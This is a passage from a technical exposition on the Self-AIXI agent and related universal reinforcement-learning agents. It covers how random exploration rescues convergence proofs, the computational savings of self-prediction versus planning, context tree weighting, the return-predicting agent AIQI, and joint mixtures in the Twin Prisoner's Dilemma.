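In the trap, the self-model gives weight 0.5 to policy A, which plays R with probability 0.1, and weight 0.5 to the agent's own policy π_S. Let τ be 0.1, so the action the agent doesn't prefer still has probability 0.05, and let the agent count only the current round's reward.

Suppose the agent starts out preferring L. Without exploration, imagining an opening R ruled out π_S and left only A. With exploration, imagining it only halves the odds of π_S against A, because π_S opens with R half as often as A does. After an opening R, the agent prefers a second R and plays it with probability 0.95, so the self-model gives a second R probability 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.383. This is far above the earlier 0.1 but just below 0.4, so the agent still prefers L for now.

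If the agent opens with R by chance and plays R again, the odds of π_S against A rise by a factor of 4.75. Starting from even odds, this gives π_S a weight of 0.83, and the agent now prefers to open with R. Even a round of L, L favours π_S slightly (0.9025 against 0.81), which in this example is enough to make the agent prefer opening with R. Once it does, each round of R, R multiplies the odds by about 90, and the predicted value of opening with R rises towards 0.95. It stays below 1 because the agent correctly expects to slip on the second action one time in twenty.

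In the long run the agent earns 0.9225 a round on average, compared with 0.4 without exploration and 1 for AIXI.

A strong prior belief in π_S could not have replaced exploration. If π_S had weight 0.999 in the original trap, imagining R would still rule out π_S, and the agent would still value R at 0.1. With exploration and the same weight, the agent values R at about 0.95 from the start. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own policy is nearly optimal, but later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions off its path, as it does with R in the trap.

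### Merging both mixtures at once

Kim and Lee compare the agent's forecast of its whole future with the true distribution. In the forecast, the agent behaves as ζ predicts and the environment behaves as ξ predicts, while the true distribution comes from π_S acting in the true environment μ. Lemma 5.2 states that the total variation distance between the two goes to zero with probability one if M contains μ and P contains π_S.

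The proof applies the Blackwell and Dubins theorem twice. The first application holds the policy at π_S and shows that the forecast under ξ merges with the forecast under μ. The second holds the environment at ξ and shows that the forecast under ζ merges with the forecast under π_S. Because ξ dominates μ, this second convergence, which is proved for histories that ξ produces, also holds for histories that μ produces. Adding the two distances shows that, for any β above zero, the total distance eventually stays below β.

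Lemma 5.2 is still an on-policy result and would hold without exploration. Exploration changes which histories count as on-policy. Any finite sequence of actions now has a positive probability, so a sufficiently accurate forecast must be roughly right about what follows each one.

### Errors on paths the agent rarely takes

Suppose the distance between the forecast and the truth is below β. A Q-value is a forecast conditional on an action, and conditioning on an unlikely action can magnify a small error. Lemma 5.4 shows that the average conditional distance, weighted by the true probability of each condition, is at most twice the unconditional distance, and so below 2β. Part of this bound covers errors about what follows the actions, and the rest covers errors about how likely the actions are.

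Since each action has probability at least τ/n, the error in its Q-value is less than 2βn/τ. For the trap with τ = 0.1, the bound is 40β.

Lemma 5.5 extends the bound to decisions further ahead. Fix any deterministic rule for choosing hypothetical actions, and let the true environment respond to them for k steps. The error in the Q-values at the end, averaged over the environment's responses and added up over the next action, is less than

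2β · (n/τ)^(k+1)

With τ = 0.1 and two actions, the bound is 800β after one hypothetical step and 16,000β after two. It grows by a factor of 20 with each step, but for any fixed number of steps it still goes to zero as β does. If τ were zero, the formula would divide by zero and give no bound.

Accurate Q-values make the one-step gap small, where the gap now concerns the agent's real policy in the real environment:

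true one-step gap(h) = maxₐ Q(π_S, μ | h, a) − V(π_S, μ | h)

The 2023 proof used ζ and ξ in place of π_S and μ. In the original trap, the gap estimated this way vanishes, but the true gap at the start of a round is 0.054. This is because the agent would earn 1 instead of 0.4 in that round if it opened with R and then followed its actual policy, and the round's reward has a weight of 0.09. The agent can't detect the true gap because its estimate of R is wrong.

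With exploration, the Q-value estimates become accurate. If every estimate is within x of the true value, the action with the highest estimate has a true value at most 2x below that of the best action. Random actions lower the value by at most another τ, since no Q-value exceeds 1, though Kim and Lee allow 2τ in their proof.

### The step that replaces the off-policy condition

Write G_μ(h) for the agent's total gap in the true environment, V∗(μ | h) − V(π_S, μ | h). Lemma 4.5 bounds it by the one-step gap now and the total gap one step later:

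G_μ(h) ≤ true one-step gap(h) + γ · Σₑ μ(e | h a′) · G_μ(h a′ e)

Here a′ is the action whose Q-value under optimal play most exceeds its Q-value under π_S. The 2023 proof reached an inequality of the same form. Catt and colleagues then introduced the off-policy condition to compare the gap after a′, which the agent may rarely take, with the gap on the agent's own path. Wyeth objects that this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion".

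Kim and Lee make no such comparison. They apply Lemma 4.5 again at the history that a′ leads to, then again at the next one, and so on for L steps, without ever returning to the agent's usual path. This gives

G_μ(h) ≤ γ^L + Σ γ^l · (average true one-step gap after l steps of a′), with l running from 0 to L − 1

The first term comes from the total gap at the end of the path, which is discounted L times because it lies L steps ahead. The only known bound on this gap is 1, so with γ = 0.9 and L = 23, the term is at most 0.089. All the other terms are one-step gaps. Because a′ depends only on the history, the actions along the path follow a deterministic rule, as Lemma 5.5 requires, so the lemma bounds each of these gaps directly.

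The final bound therefore does not need the off-policy condition in Lemma 4.5, and removing that condition takes both exploration and unrolling. Without exploration, the bound would include one-step gaps at histories that the merging result does not cover, and without unrolling, the total gap after a′ would remain on the right-hand side. The number L appears only in the proof. The agent still compares single actions, unlike the planners of Meulemans and colleagues, which search many steps ahead.

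Putting the bounds together gives, from some time on,

G_μ(h) < γ^L + Σ γ^l · [4β · (n/τ)^(l+1) + 2τ]

Kim and Lee write out this last step only for another agent, which predicts its returns directly, and say that the proof carries over to Self-AIXI "almost verbatim". That seems right, because the other agent's bound has two extra terms, one for rounding returns and one for cutting them off at a horizon, and Self-AIXI does neither.

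### Optimal in the true environment

For a fixed τ, one can choose L arbitrarily large and then choose β small enough for that L. Only the exploration term remains in the limit, so the agent's gap eventually stays below any bound greater than 2τ/(1 − γ). For any ε, Self-AIXI is therefore strongly asymptotically ε-optimal if the exploration rate is small enough.

With γ = 0.9 the limiting bound is 20τ, which is 0.1 for τ = 0.005. For τ = 0.1 the bound is 2. No gap can exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the trap as described above, where the agent's actual shortfall is only about 0.037 at the start of a round.

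The result still requires M to contain the true environment and P to contain the exploring policy, including its random actions. The reflective-oracle classes of Wyeth and colleagues can meet the second requirement, because a program with access to the oracle can flip a coin before consulting the oracle about which action is best.

The discount matters too. Kim and Lee extend their proofs to discounts that shrink faster than some geometric sequence. An agent whose horizon keeps growing is harder to handle. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the rewards more than L steps ahead make up t/(t + L) of the total weight at time t. This share falls to a tenth only when L = 9t, so no fixed L works for every t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for this discount, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments.

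With those assumptions, the agent comes close to the best possible value in μ itself, which AIXI in general does not. In the earlier example with the generous and barren environments, AIXI plays L forever if the generous one has a weight of 0.05. An exploring agent with τ = 0.1 also prefers L at first, but it opens with R by chance in one round out of 20. A second R is then its best action, since L would certainly earn nothing. It takes about 21 rounds on average to try R, R. If the environment is generous, the agent learns this from the result and then earns 0.9225 a round, while AIXI earns 0.4. If the environment is barren, the agent earns 0.38 a round and AIXI earns 0.4.

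Little of this is due to self-prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* argues that AIXI fails because a discounting agent has too little time to explore, so the biases of its prior persist. Meulemans and colleagues also recommend adding exploration to AIXI. They mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. If AIXI expects endless punishment for leaving some arbitrary policy, a single random departure would show it that the punishment doesn't come. A fair comparison would therefore add exploration to both AIXI and Self-AIXI.

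Lemma 4.7 extends the result to the mixture environment ξ. The agent's gap in ξ is at most the posterior-weighted average of its gaps in the environments of M, because AIXI's policy cannot do better in any environment than the optimal policy for that environment. An environment that keeps some weight forever could have produced the history, and the agent's gap in it eventually falls to ε or below. Finitely many such environments hold nearly all the weight, and the rest contribute almost nothing because no gap exceeds 1.

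The exploring agent's value, judged by its own beliefs, thus ends up within ε of AIXI's. Catt and colleagues had claimed in Theorem 18 that this difference goes to zero in expectation. The new result holds with probability one and without the off-policy condition, but it leaves an error of up to ε. It also applies to a modified agent, so it doesn't prove the original conjecture, which was about an agent that never explores. The implication holds in only one direction, since an agent that always plays L can be optimal by its own beliefs alone.

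### The accuracy the proof asks for

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but one can work out how accurate the agent's forecast must be before the guarantee applies. Theorem 4.6, which Kim and Lee state for the return-predicting agent, divides the permitted error ε into five equal parts, one for each source of error. Take ε = 0.5, which is half the full range of possible values, with γ = 0.9 and two actions. The theorem then requires

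- an exploration rate of at most ε(1 − γ)/10, or 0.005
- a path of L = 23 steps, one more than it takes for γ^L to fall below ε/5 = 0.1

The formula for the tolerance is

β = ετ / (20n) · 1 / Σ (γn/τ)^l, with l running from 0 to L − 1

The ratio γn/τ is 360, so the sum is about 1.7 × 10⁵⁶ and β is about 4 × 10⁻⁶¹. The agent's forecast of its entire future must be within β of the truth in total variation distance.

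The number is so small because the proof covers the worst case, a path on which the agent would have to make 23 particular random choices in a row. Each choice has a probability of at least 0.0025, so the whole sequence has a probability of at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁰. The forecast can carry information about what follows the sequence only if its error is smaller than the sequence's probability.

This is a sufficient condition, and nobody has measured how much accuracy the agent needs in practice. The required tolerance also depends on how the proof divides up the error. Self-AIXI doesn't need two of the five parts, and if L is only 10, a tolerance of about 5 × 10⁻²⁸ guarantees the same ε. More importantly, a useful departure from the agent's habits seldom consists of random actions alone. In the trap, a single random R is enough, because the agent then prefers to play the second R. Environments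 that reward only a long, specific sequence of otherwise pointless actions come much closer to the worst case.

Lowering the exploration rate τ reduces the final error but requires a smaller tolerance β. With L = 23, halving τ shrinks the permitted β by a factor of more than eight million.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Random exploration also resolves the counterexample of Meulemans and colleagues, in which "up" gives a reward of 0.85 until the agent first plays "down", and "down" gives a reward of 1 only if the previous action was also "down". With τ = 0.005, the agent first plays "down" at random after about 400 steps on average. It can then no longer earn 0.85 from "up", but it sees that another "down" would give 1, plays it, and goes on to earn about 0.995 per step.

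If one rule changes so that "down" never gives any reward, the best policy is to play "up" forever. The exploring agent still plays "down" after about 400 steps and gets no reward from then on. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly, because the random choice doesn't depend on what it knows.

By the theorem's standard, this agent succeeds. Before the fatal action, its value is 0.829, only 0.021 below the best possible. Afterwards the gap is zero, as it is for any agent in an inescapable state. Lattimore and Hutter call this problem an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* presents it as a reason to doubt asymptotic optimality as a standard, since an agent can meet the weak version by entering traps.

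Self-AIXI allows for its own slips when it chooses a path, because its self-model predicts them. Suppose it can choose once between a path that always gives a reward of 0.8 and the path that gives 0.85 until the first "down". With γ = 0.9 the dangerous path is worth 0.829, so the agent takes it and eventually loses all further reward. With γ = 0.99 that path is worth only 0.680, so a more patient agent takes a safe path when one is available.

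Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. Such an agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which the paper calls being incapacitated. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

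The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. If it tried some course of action only finitely many times, it would be ignoring a computable environment that looks the same so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. If destruction remains possible, infinitely many tries will eventually cause it.

An agent with a fixed exploration rate doesn't need the lemma or the assumption about maximal reward. It carries out any sequence of k actions with probability at least (τ/n)^k at every opportunity, so it tries everything, and the second half of the argument applies to it directly. Lowering the rate only delays falling into a trap. With τ = 0.005 and two available actions, a trap triggered by three particular actions in a row catches the agent after at most about 64 million opportunities on average. The 2026 result meets, up to ε, the standard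 that Catt and colleagues rejected partly because of this danger.

Letting the exploration rate fall over time does not obviously help. Cohen and colleagues consider a rate of 1/t at step t and an environment that reveals something important only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to 1, so the agent may well never explore at any of them. A fixed rate avoids this problem but leaves a permanent error. Kim and Lee's proof also relies on the fixed rate, since its bounds divide by τ. They suggest studying exploration that seeks out information, though only for their return-predicting agent. Information-seeking agents explore less as they run out of things to learn, but the theorem about destruction also applies to them.

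Given this, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Like Self-AIXI, Mentee keeps a mixture over policies, but the mixture models the mentor's policy and is updated only on the mentor's actions. Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching, and the probability of deferring goes to zero over time. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, but this may be far from optimal, and it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

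## What self-prediction saves in computation and costs in data

With random exploration, Self-AIXI can come close to optimal behaviour while comparing only single actions. Its exact calculation is still as large as AIXI's, but random sampling gives good estimates of its Q-values with a tiny fraction of the computation. In exchange, the agent has to learn from its own actions some of what a planner would work out in advance.

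### One decision, calculated both ways

Suppose an agent has 4 actions, the environment can return 10 percepts, and the agent looks 10 steps ahead. Each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 40, so the full expectimax tree has 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, leaves. A computer that examined a billion leaves per second would need about four months for one decision.

Self-AIXI's formula averages over the same 10¹⁶ futures, but the agent can estimate this average from a random sample. To evaluate an action, it simulates futures, called rollouts, by drawing percepts from ξ and its own later actions from ζ up to the horizon. The mean reward over many rollouts approaches the action's Q-value.

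Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many rollouts are enough. If the total reward of each rollout lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the mean of n independent rollouts misses the true value by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). For all four estimates to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, it is enough that

4 · 2 · exp(−2n · 0.05²) ≤ 0.05

This requires n to be about 1,015. With four actions and ten steps per rollout, the decision takes about 40,600 simulated steps.

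The number of possible percepts does not appear in this calculation, and a longer horizon only makes each rollout longer. With γ = 0.9, the first 10 steps carry 65% of the total discount weight, and the first 44 carry 99%. Looking 44 steps ahead increases the rollouts' total to about 179,000 simulated steps, while the full tree grows to about 3 × 10⁷⁰ leaves.

Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many rollouts, or about 101,500 per action. With an error of 0.05, two estimates can err in opposite directions and make an action look best when it is up to 0.1 worse than another. In the trap with γ = 0.9, opening with R would have raised the agent's true value by only 0.054, so errors of this size could hide the difference even with a perfect self-model.

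### Why nested maxima are harder to sample

Self-AIXI can use rollouts because ζ supplies the later actions. AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the best ones, so a rollout would have to solve another planning problem at each imagined history to find the next action.

Trying each action once at that history and keeping the highest reward overestimates the value of the best action, because the maximum of several noisy samples is too high on average. Suppose four actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Every action has an expected reward of 0.5, but the highest of four single samples averages 0.94. Repeating this procedure and averaging the results does not remove the bias. The planner instead needs many samples of every action at each imagined history, and each sample leads to a new history where the planner needs many more.

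Uncertainty about the environment causes a similar problem. Self-AIXI's Q-value is a weighted sum over policies and environments, so one can get an unbiased sample of it from a single run. To do this, one draws an environment according to the weights w(ν | h) and a policy according to the updated weights ω(π | h a), then runs the policy in the environment to the horizon.

Planning separately in each environment and averaging the results would overestimate AIXI's value. Suppose the generous and barren environments have weight 0.5 each, and only one round counts. The best plan for the mixture is to open with R, which is worth 0.5. The best plan for the generous environment earns 1 there and the best plan for the barren one earns 0.4 there, which averages to 0.7, but no policy can average that much without knowing which environment it is in.

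### Planners that avoid the full tree

Comparing 40,600 steps with 10¹⁶ leaves overstates Self-AIXI's advantage, because practical planners don't build the full tree either. Sparse sampling still maximizes over actions but draws only a fixed number of percepts after each imagined action. With two draws, the tree in the example has 8¹⁰, or about a billion, leaves. Its size no longer depends on how many percepts are possible, which helps greatly if a percept is a camera image, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon. Two draws also give poor estimates. With 1,015 draws per action, the tree would have about 10³⁶ leaves, far more than the full tree, because the planner would keep drawing the same ten percepts.

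Monte Carlo tree search samples more selectively. In the version Veness and colleagues use to approximate AIXI, each simulation starts at the current history and moves down a partial tree, favouring actions that look good or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new history, it adds that history to the tree and finishes with a rollout, normally of random actions. It then updates the average reward of every history it passed through. Over many simulations the search concentrates on promising actions, so the averages move towards the value of the best plan.

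A thousand such simulations with a horizon of 10 take at most 10,000 simulated steps, fewer than the rollouts in the example. Veness and colleagues report good performance on most of their test tasks with about a thousand simulations, but two tasks that needed more planning took 25,000 simulations and over ten seconds per decision. The search is proven to find the best plan only as the number of simulations goes to infinity, whereas Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the accuracy of Self-AIXI's estimates after a known number of rollouts.

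But the tree search tries to estimate the value of the best plan, whereas the rollouts estimate the value of one chosen action followed by predicted behaviour. Any agent that only tries to improve a single action can use rollouts this way, whether or not it learns a self-model. Veness and colleagues tested such a planner, which chose later actions at random. Its average reward was within 0.05 of the tree search's on seven of eight tasks, but on the eighth it averaged −0.97 while the tree search averaged 3.97. They suspect that most of their tasks needed little planning. Rollouts therefore save computation at each decision by planning less, and the self-model is meant to make up for this over time by supplying later actions that are better than random ones.

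### Context tree weighting

The count of 40,600 steps assumes the agent can sample from both mixtures. No program can do this exactly if M and P contain all computable environments and policies, so Self-AIXI remains incomputable, as Catt and colleagues acknowledge. A limit-computable version would not help much in practice. With a finite class, the agent can update every candidate's weight after each step, but this is too slow for the enormous classes a general agent needs.

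Context tree weighting, or CTW, is an algorithm that averages over a very large class without examining its members one by one. It predicts a sequence of bits, so one first encodes actions and percepts as bits. Each candidate in the class is a suffix tree, which uses the most recent bits to select a context and has a separate prediction for each context. If a context has so far been followed by a zeros and b ones, the predicted probability of another one is

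(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

For example, if R is encoded as 1 and the agent has played R nine times and L never in some context, the predicted probability of R there is 9.5/10 = 0.95.

The agent doesn't know how many recent bits matter, so CTW averages over every tree shape up to a maximum depth D. There are 5 shapes for D = 2, 26 for D = 3 and 458,330 for D = 5. CTW stores a single tree of full depth and computes, for each internal node,

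P(node) = ½ · P(node as a leaf) + ½ · P(left child) · P(right child)

Each P is the probability assigned to the bits observed so far in that context. The first term covers the shapes that end at this node, and the second covers every combination of shapes below it. The value at the root is therefore the exact weighted average over all shapes, with more weight on simpler ones. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path through the tree, so for D = 5 the algorithm updates 6 nodes instead of 458,330 separate models.

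Veness and colleagues use CTW as an environment model by having it predict only the percept bits, with the action bits as context. A self-model instead predicts the action bits and uses the percept bits as context. In the running example, an action takes 2 bits and a percept 4. With a depth of 32, each simulated step involves 6 × 33 = 198 nodes, and the whole decision involves about 8 million, which an ordinary computer can handle.

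A depth of 32 bits covers only about the last five steps, so this self-model cannot represent a policy that depends on anything earlier. Self-AIXI's policy depends on its whole history through the weights of both mixtures, so we have no reason to expect the self-model's class to contain it. If the class does not contain it, the grain-of-truth condition fails and the convergence theorems do not apply.

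Even when the agent always plays R, CTW never assigns R probability 1. After n Rs in a context, the predicted probability of L there is 1/(2(n + 1)), and these probabilities sum to infinity. So however long the agent has played R, the model predicts that L will eventually occur, and its forecast of the infinite future never merges with the truth. Discounting makes this error almost harmless, because after 10,000 Rs the predicted chance of an L in the next 44 steps is only about 0.2%.

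Catt and colleagues also mention a richer class that contains all probability distributions of logarithmic complexity. The mixture over this class belongs to the class and can be computed in polynomial time. They leave open whether a similar class of policies could contain Self-AIXI.

### Sequence models as self-models

For practical agents, Catt and colleagues suggest approximating both ξ and ζ with large sequence models, such as the transformers behind language models. These can learn patterns over far longer histories than a context tree can. They suit Self-AIXI because it requires only predictions of actions and percepts, which the agent turns into goal-directed behaviour by choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Each step would take much more computation, though. If each simulated step requires one network run for the action and another for the percept, the decision in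 the example takes about 81,000 runs.

The policy improvement inequality holds for any self-model, but sampling error can still lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

The learning guarantee does not carry over to a trained network, because the network need not dominate the agent's policy. An update that improves its predictions in one situation may worsen them in another, and its predictions after actions the agent rarely takes may depend on accidents of training. Catt and colleagues concede that the guarantees no longer hold with a black-box predictor, but also present them as an advantage over similar ad hoc methods. Only the Bayesian agent has that advantage, so a version built on a neural network would need its own evidence.

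### Where the planning work goes

A planner that uses tree search doesn't have to throw away all its earlier work. Veness and colleagues point out that it can keep the part of its tree that follows from the action it took and the percept it received. But that part helps only with futures of the current history, whereas a learned policy can apply to any similar situation.

Self-AIXI spreads the work of planning over real time steps. In a ten-step version of the two-step task, each round consists of ten choices between L and R. Ten Rs in a row earn 1, a round that opens with L earns 0.4, and every other round earns 0. An agent that knows the rules and searches all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 action sequences plays ten Rs in the first round.

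Suppose instead that Self-AIXI knows the rules and evaluates one round at a time. Its self-model keeps a separate count for each number of Rs played so far in the round and uses the CTW formula for single contexts. At first it gives R a probability of ½ in each of these contexts. After an opening R, it therefore gives nine more Rs a probability of 1 in 512, so opening with R is worth about 0.002. The agent opens with L instead, and without exploration it does so in every later round.

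With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent opens with R by chance in one round out of 20. In those rounds it prefers R at every later step, because L would earn nothing. After four rounds of uninterrupted Rs, the self-model predicts each later R with probability 0.9, and opening with R is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. After a fifth such round it is worth 0.46, more than the 0.4 for L, so the agent starts opening with R deliberately. Five chance openings take about 100 rounds on average, and random choices of L at later steps make the wait longer.

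The agent has therefore replaced a search of 1,024 sequences with at least 1,000 real actions on average, and in most of those rounds it earned 0.4 instead of 1. The exchange can still be worthwhile, but it is a poor one if experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, or if the task changes before the agent has repeated it many times.

### A limit on prediction errors

Bayesian learning does limit how much evidence the self-model needs to predict the agent. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality for ζ and averaging over histories gives

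Σₜ E[ KL(π_S ‖ ζ) at step t ] ≤ ln(1/ω(π_S))

This KL divergence is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Veness and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for environments, and the same argument holds with policy and environment swapped.

If π_S has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total expected divergence is at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69 nats, however long the agent runs. The expected number of steps at which the divergence exceeds 0.01 nats is then at most about 6,900. If the class lacks π_S but contains a close substitute, the bound uses the substitute's prior weight and adds its total divergence from π_S. A substitute with weight 2⁻⁵⁰ and a total divergence of 30 nats gives a bound of about 65 nats.

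An agent can predict its own actions well and still behave badly. In the original trap, π_S had a prior weight of 0.5, so the total divergence was at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the agent never improved. The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors occur. If two candidate policies agree for a million steps and then differ, the self-model can't distinguish them until they differ.

Exploration forces the agent to test other actions, but the bound weights errors on rare paths by how often the agent takes those paths. With two actions and τ = 0.005, a path of three particular random actions has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. If the self-model were wrong by one nat about the action that follows, each opportunity would add about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats to the total expected error. Under a bound of 69 nats, the self-model could keep making this error for more than four billion opportunities. The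 very small tolerance in Kim and Lee's proof comes from the same difficulty.

Veness and colleagues prove a rate for value estimates when CTW is the environment model. If suffix trees of limited depth can represent the true environment, the average squared error in the estimated value of a policy falls in proportion to (log b)/b over b steps. The bound includes a factor of 2H³, where H is the planning horizon, which is 2,000 for H = 10. The bound covers how quickly an agent learns how much reward its behaviour will bring, but not how quickly the behaviour improves.

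Neither Catt and colleagues nor Kim and Lee give a rate at which Self-AIXI approaches good behaviour. A useful rate for all computable environments is unlikely, because rewards in some of them are very hard to find. Suppose an environment gives a reward only after the agent enters a password of 20 binary actions, with no hints. If every password is equally likely, any agent needs about 500,000 attempts on average, and each extra action doubles that number. But specifying the password adds only about 20 bits to the environment's description, or 14 nats to the bound on the environment model's prediction error. A bound on learning time that used only the prior weights would therefore have to grow exponentially with the length of the description. The same is true of AIXI, so a practical guarantee for either agent would have to assume a narrower class of environments.

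## Agents that predict returns or model actions and percepts jointly

To evaluate an action, Self-AIXI must simulate many possible futures, combining its predictions of the environment and of its own actions. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts returns without this simulation. They present it as the first model-free agent (one without an explicit environment model) that is provably close to optimal in general reinforcement learning. An earlier algorithm, Compress and Control, also predicted returns, but its analysis covers only environments whose full state the agent can see.

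### Predicting the return

AIQI learns from its H-step return, the discounted reward it collects over H steps starting at time t:

R = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · rₜ₊ₖ, with k running from 0 to H − 1

It rounds this number down to a multiple of 1/M, which gives the discretised return z. Rounding leaves the predictor only M possible values to consider and introduces an error of less than 1/M. But M must be large enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones. In the two-step task with γ = 0.9 and H = 2, where the reward comes at the second step, a round of R, R has a return of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, and a round that starts with L has a return of 0.036. Both round down to 0 with M = 10, but they become 0.09 and 0.03 with M = 100.

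A Bayesian predictor of returns learns from earlier returns, but the agent can compute a return only after receiving all the rewards it covers. Suppose each return covers H = 3 steps and the agent is about to act at step 10. It knows the rewards up to step 9, so it can compute the return of step 7, which covers steps 7, 8 and 9. It can't yet compute the return of step 8, which includes the reward of step 10. If the agent tried to record a return after every action, the latest entries would always be missing.

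Kim and Lee solve this by using N predictors in rotation, where N is at least H, and inserting a return only every N steps in the history each predictor receives. With N = 3, the predictor for step 10 receives the returns of steps 1, 4 and 7, the one for step 11 receives those of steps 2, 5 and 8, and the one for step 12 receives those of steps 3, 6 and 9. The first predictor is used again at step 13, and by then the return of step 10 is complete. Each predictor also receives every action and percept so far.

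Each predictor is a mixture ψ over a class of candidate return-predictors φ. Its weights change only when it receives a return:

new weight of φ = old weight · φ(z | h a) / ψ(z | h a)

Here h is the history with the available returns inserted. A candidate uses actions and percepts to make its prediction, but they don't count as evidence for or against the candidate.

To choose an action, AIQI computes the expected return for each one:

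Q̂(h, a) = Σ z · ψ(z | h a), summed over the M possible values of z

The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random, which it does at rate τ. With four actions, it needs four predicted distributions per decision, whereas the rollouts for Self-AIXI took about 40,600 simulated steps. In the two-step task with τ = 0.1, an agent that has learned to choose R again after R does so with probability 0.95. Its estimate for choosing R first then approaches 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.0855, well above the 0.03 for L.

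### AIQI's guarantee and its grain of truth

With suitable settings, AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, and its value in the mixture environment ends up within ε of AIXI's. The same proof covers Self-AIXI with random exploration. For ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires a small exploration rate, at least 200 return levels, a horizon of 51 steps and a period N of at least 73.

N exceeds H here because the proof follows hypothetical paths up to 22 steps into the future, and the predictor for the end of such a path must already have all the returns it needs. Each of the 73 predictors receives only about 137 returns in the first 10,000 steps, so AIQI saves computation but needs considerably more data.

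AIQI's grain-of-truth condition requires every predictor's class to contain the true distribution of returns, given the history and the next action, when AIQI acts in the true environment. That distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictors, so self-reference remains a problem even without a self-model. Kim and Lee resolve it with a reflective oracle, as Wyeth and colleagues did for Self-AIXI.

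This condition may be easier to meet than Self-AIXI's in some environments. If the percepts are camera images, a good environment model has to predict the images, whereas a return-predictor can ignore any detail that doesn't affect reward. In other cases the return may be harder to predict, since it depends on many steps of interaction.

"Model-free" also describes only what AIQI predicts. In a universal class, a candidate return-predictor can be a program that simulates the environment and the agent and adds up the rewards. AIQI can't separate the simulated environment from the simulated agent to evaluate a different policy, so returns from another policy's behaviour can mislead it.

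### Two mixtures or one

AIQI merges the effects of environment and policy into a single number. Another design keeps detailed predictions of both but learns them together. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat Self-AIXI's two mixtures as a special case of a joint mixture, in which each pair of a policy and an environment has the weight

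w(π, ν) = ω(π) · w(ν)

Actions change only the first factor and percepts only the second, so the agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment stay independent.

Meulemans and colleagues drop this independence. Their agents have a single mixture ρ over "universes". Each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts, and the weights change twice at every step:

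w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h a e) = w(λ | h a) · λ(e | h a) / ρ(e | h a)

The agent's actions can now change its beliefs about the environment, and its percepts can change its beliefs about its own policy. This matters when the environment contains other agents that think like it does. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself.

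The same reasoning applies when the agent is less sure that the other player is similar. Suppose both players earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent gives probability 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting and 0.05 to each mixed outcome. Under the joint mixture, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.1 if it defects. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and defection 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the agent cooperates. With separate mixtures, the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Cooperation is then worth 0.3 and defection 0.6, so the agent defects.

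Two copies with the joint mixture earn 0.6 each, and two copies with separate mixtures earn 0.2 each. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't change the other player's, and that defecting earns more against either choice. The objection is right if the other player is unrelated, and the agent then earns 0.2 or 0.4 less by cooperating, depending on the other player's choice. With these rewards, the agent should cooperate only if it expects the other player's choice to match its own with probability above about 0.71.

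Meulemans and colleagues argue that such similarities are common because AI agents may run on the same base model, organisms share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. They also prove that a simplicity prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two different ones. The theorem doesn't imply that this information is enough to change a decision, so a universal agent won't necessarily cooperate with every agent that resembles it.

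Joint mixtures also lead to different outcomes in games. Several AIQI agents that meet the conditions of the theorem converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, they defect. Agents with a joint mixture and a grain of truth converge instead to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These beliefs can remain wrong because, for example, an agent that always cooperates never observes what the others would do if it defected.

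The choice between one mixture and two is separate from the choice between planning and self-prediction. An agent with a joint mixture can plan fully and ignore the predictions of its own actions, or it can use those predictions, as Self-AIXI does, and compare only single actions. The second version has the weakness shown by Theorem C.24.

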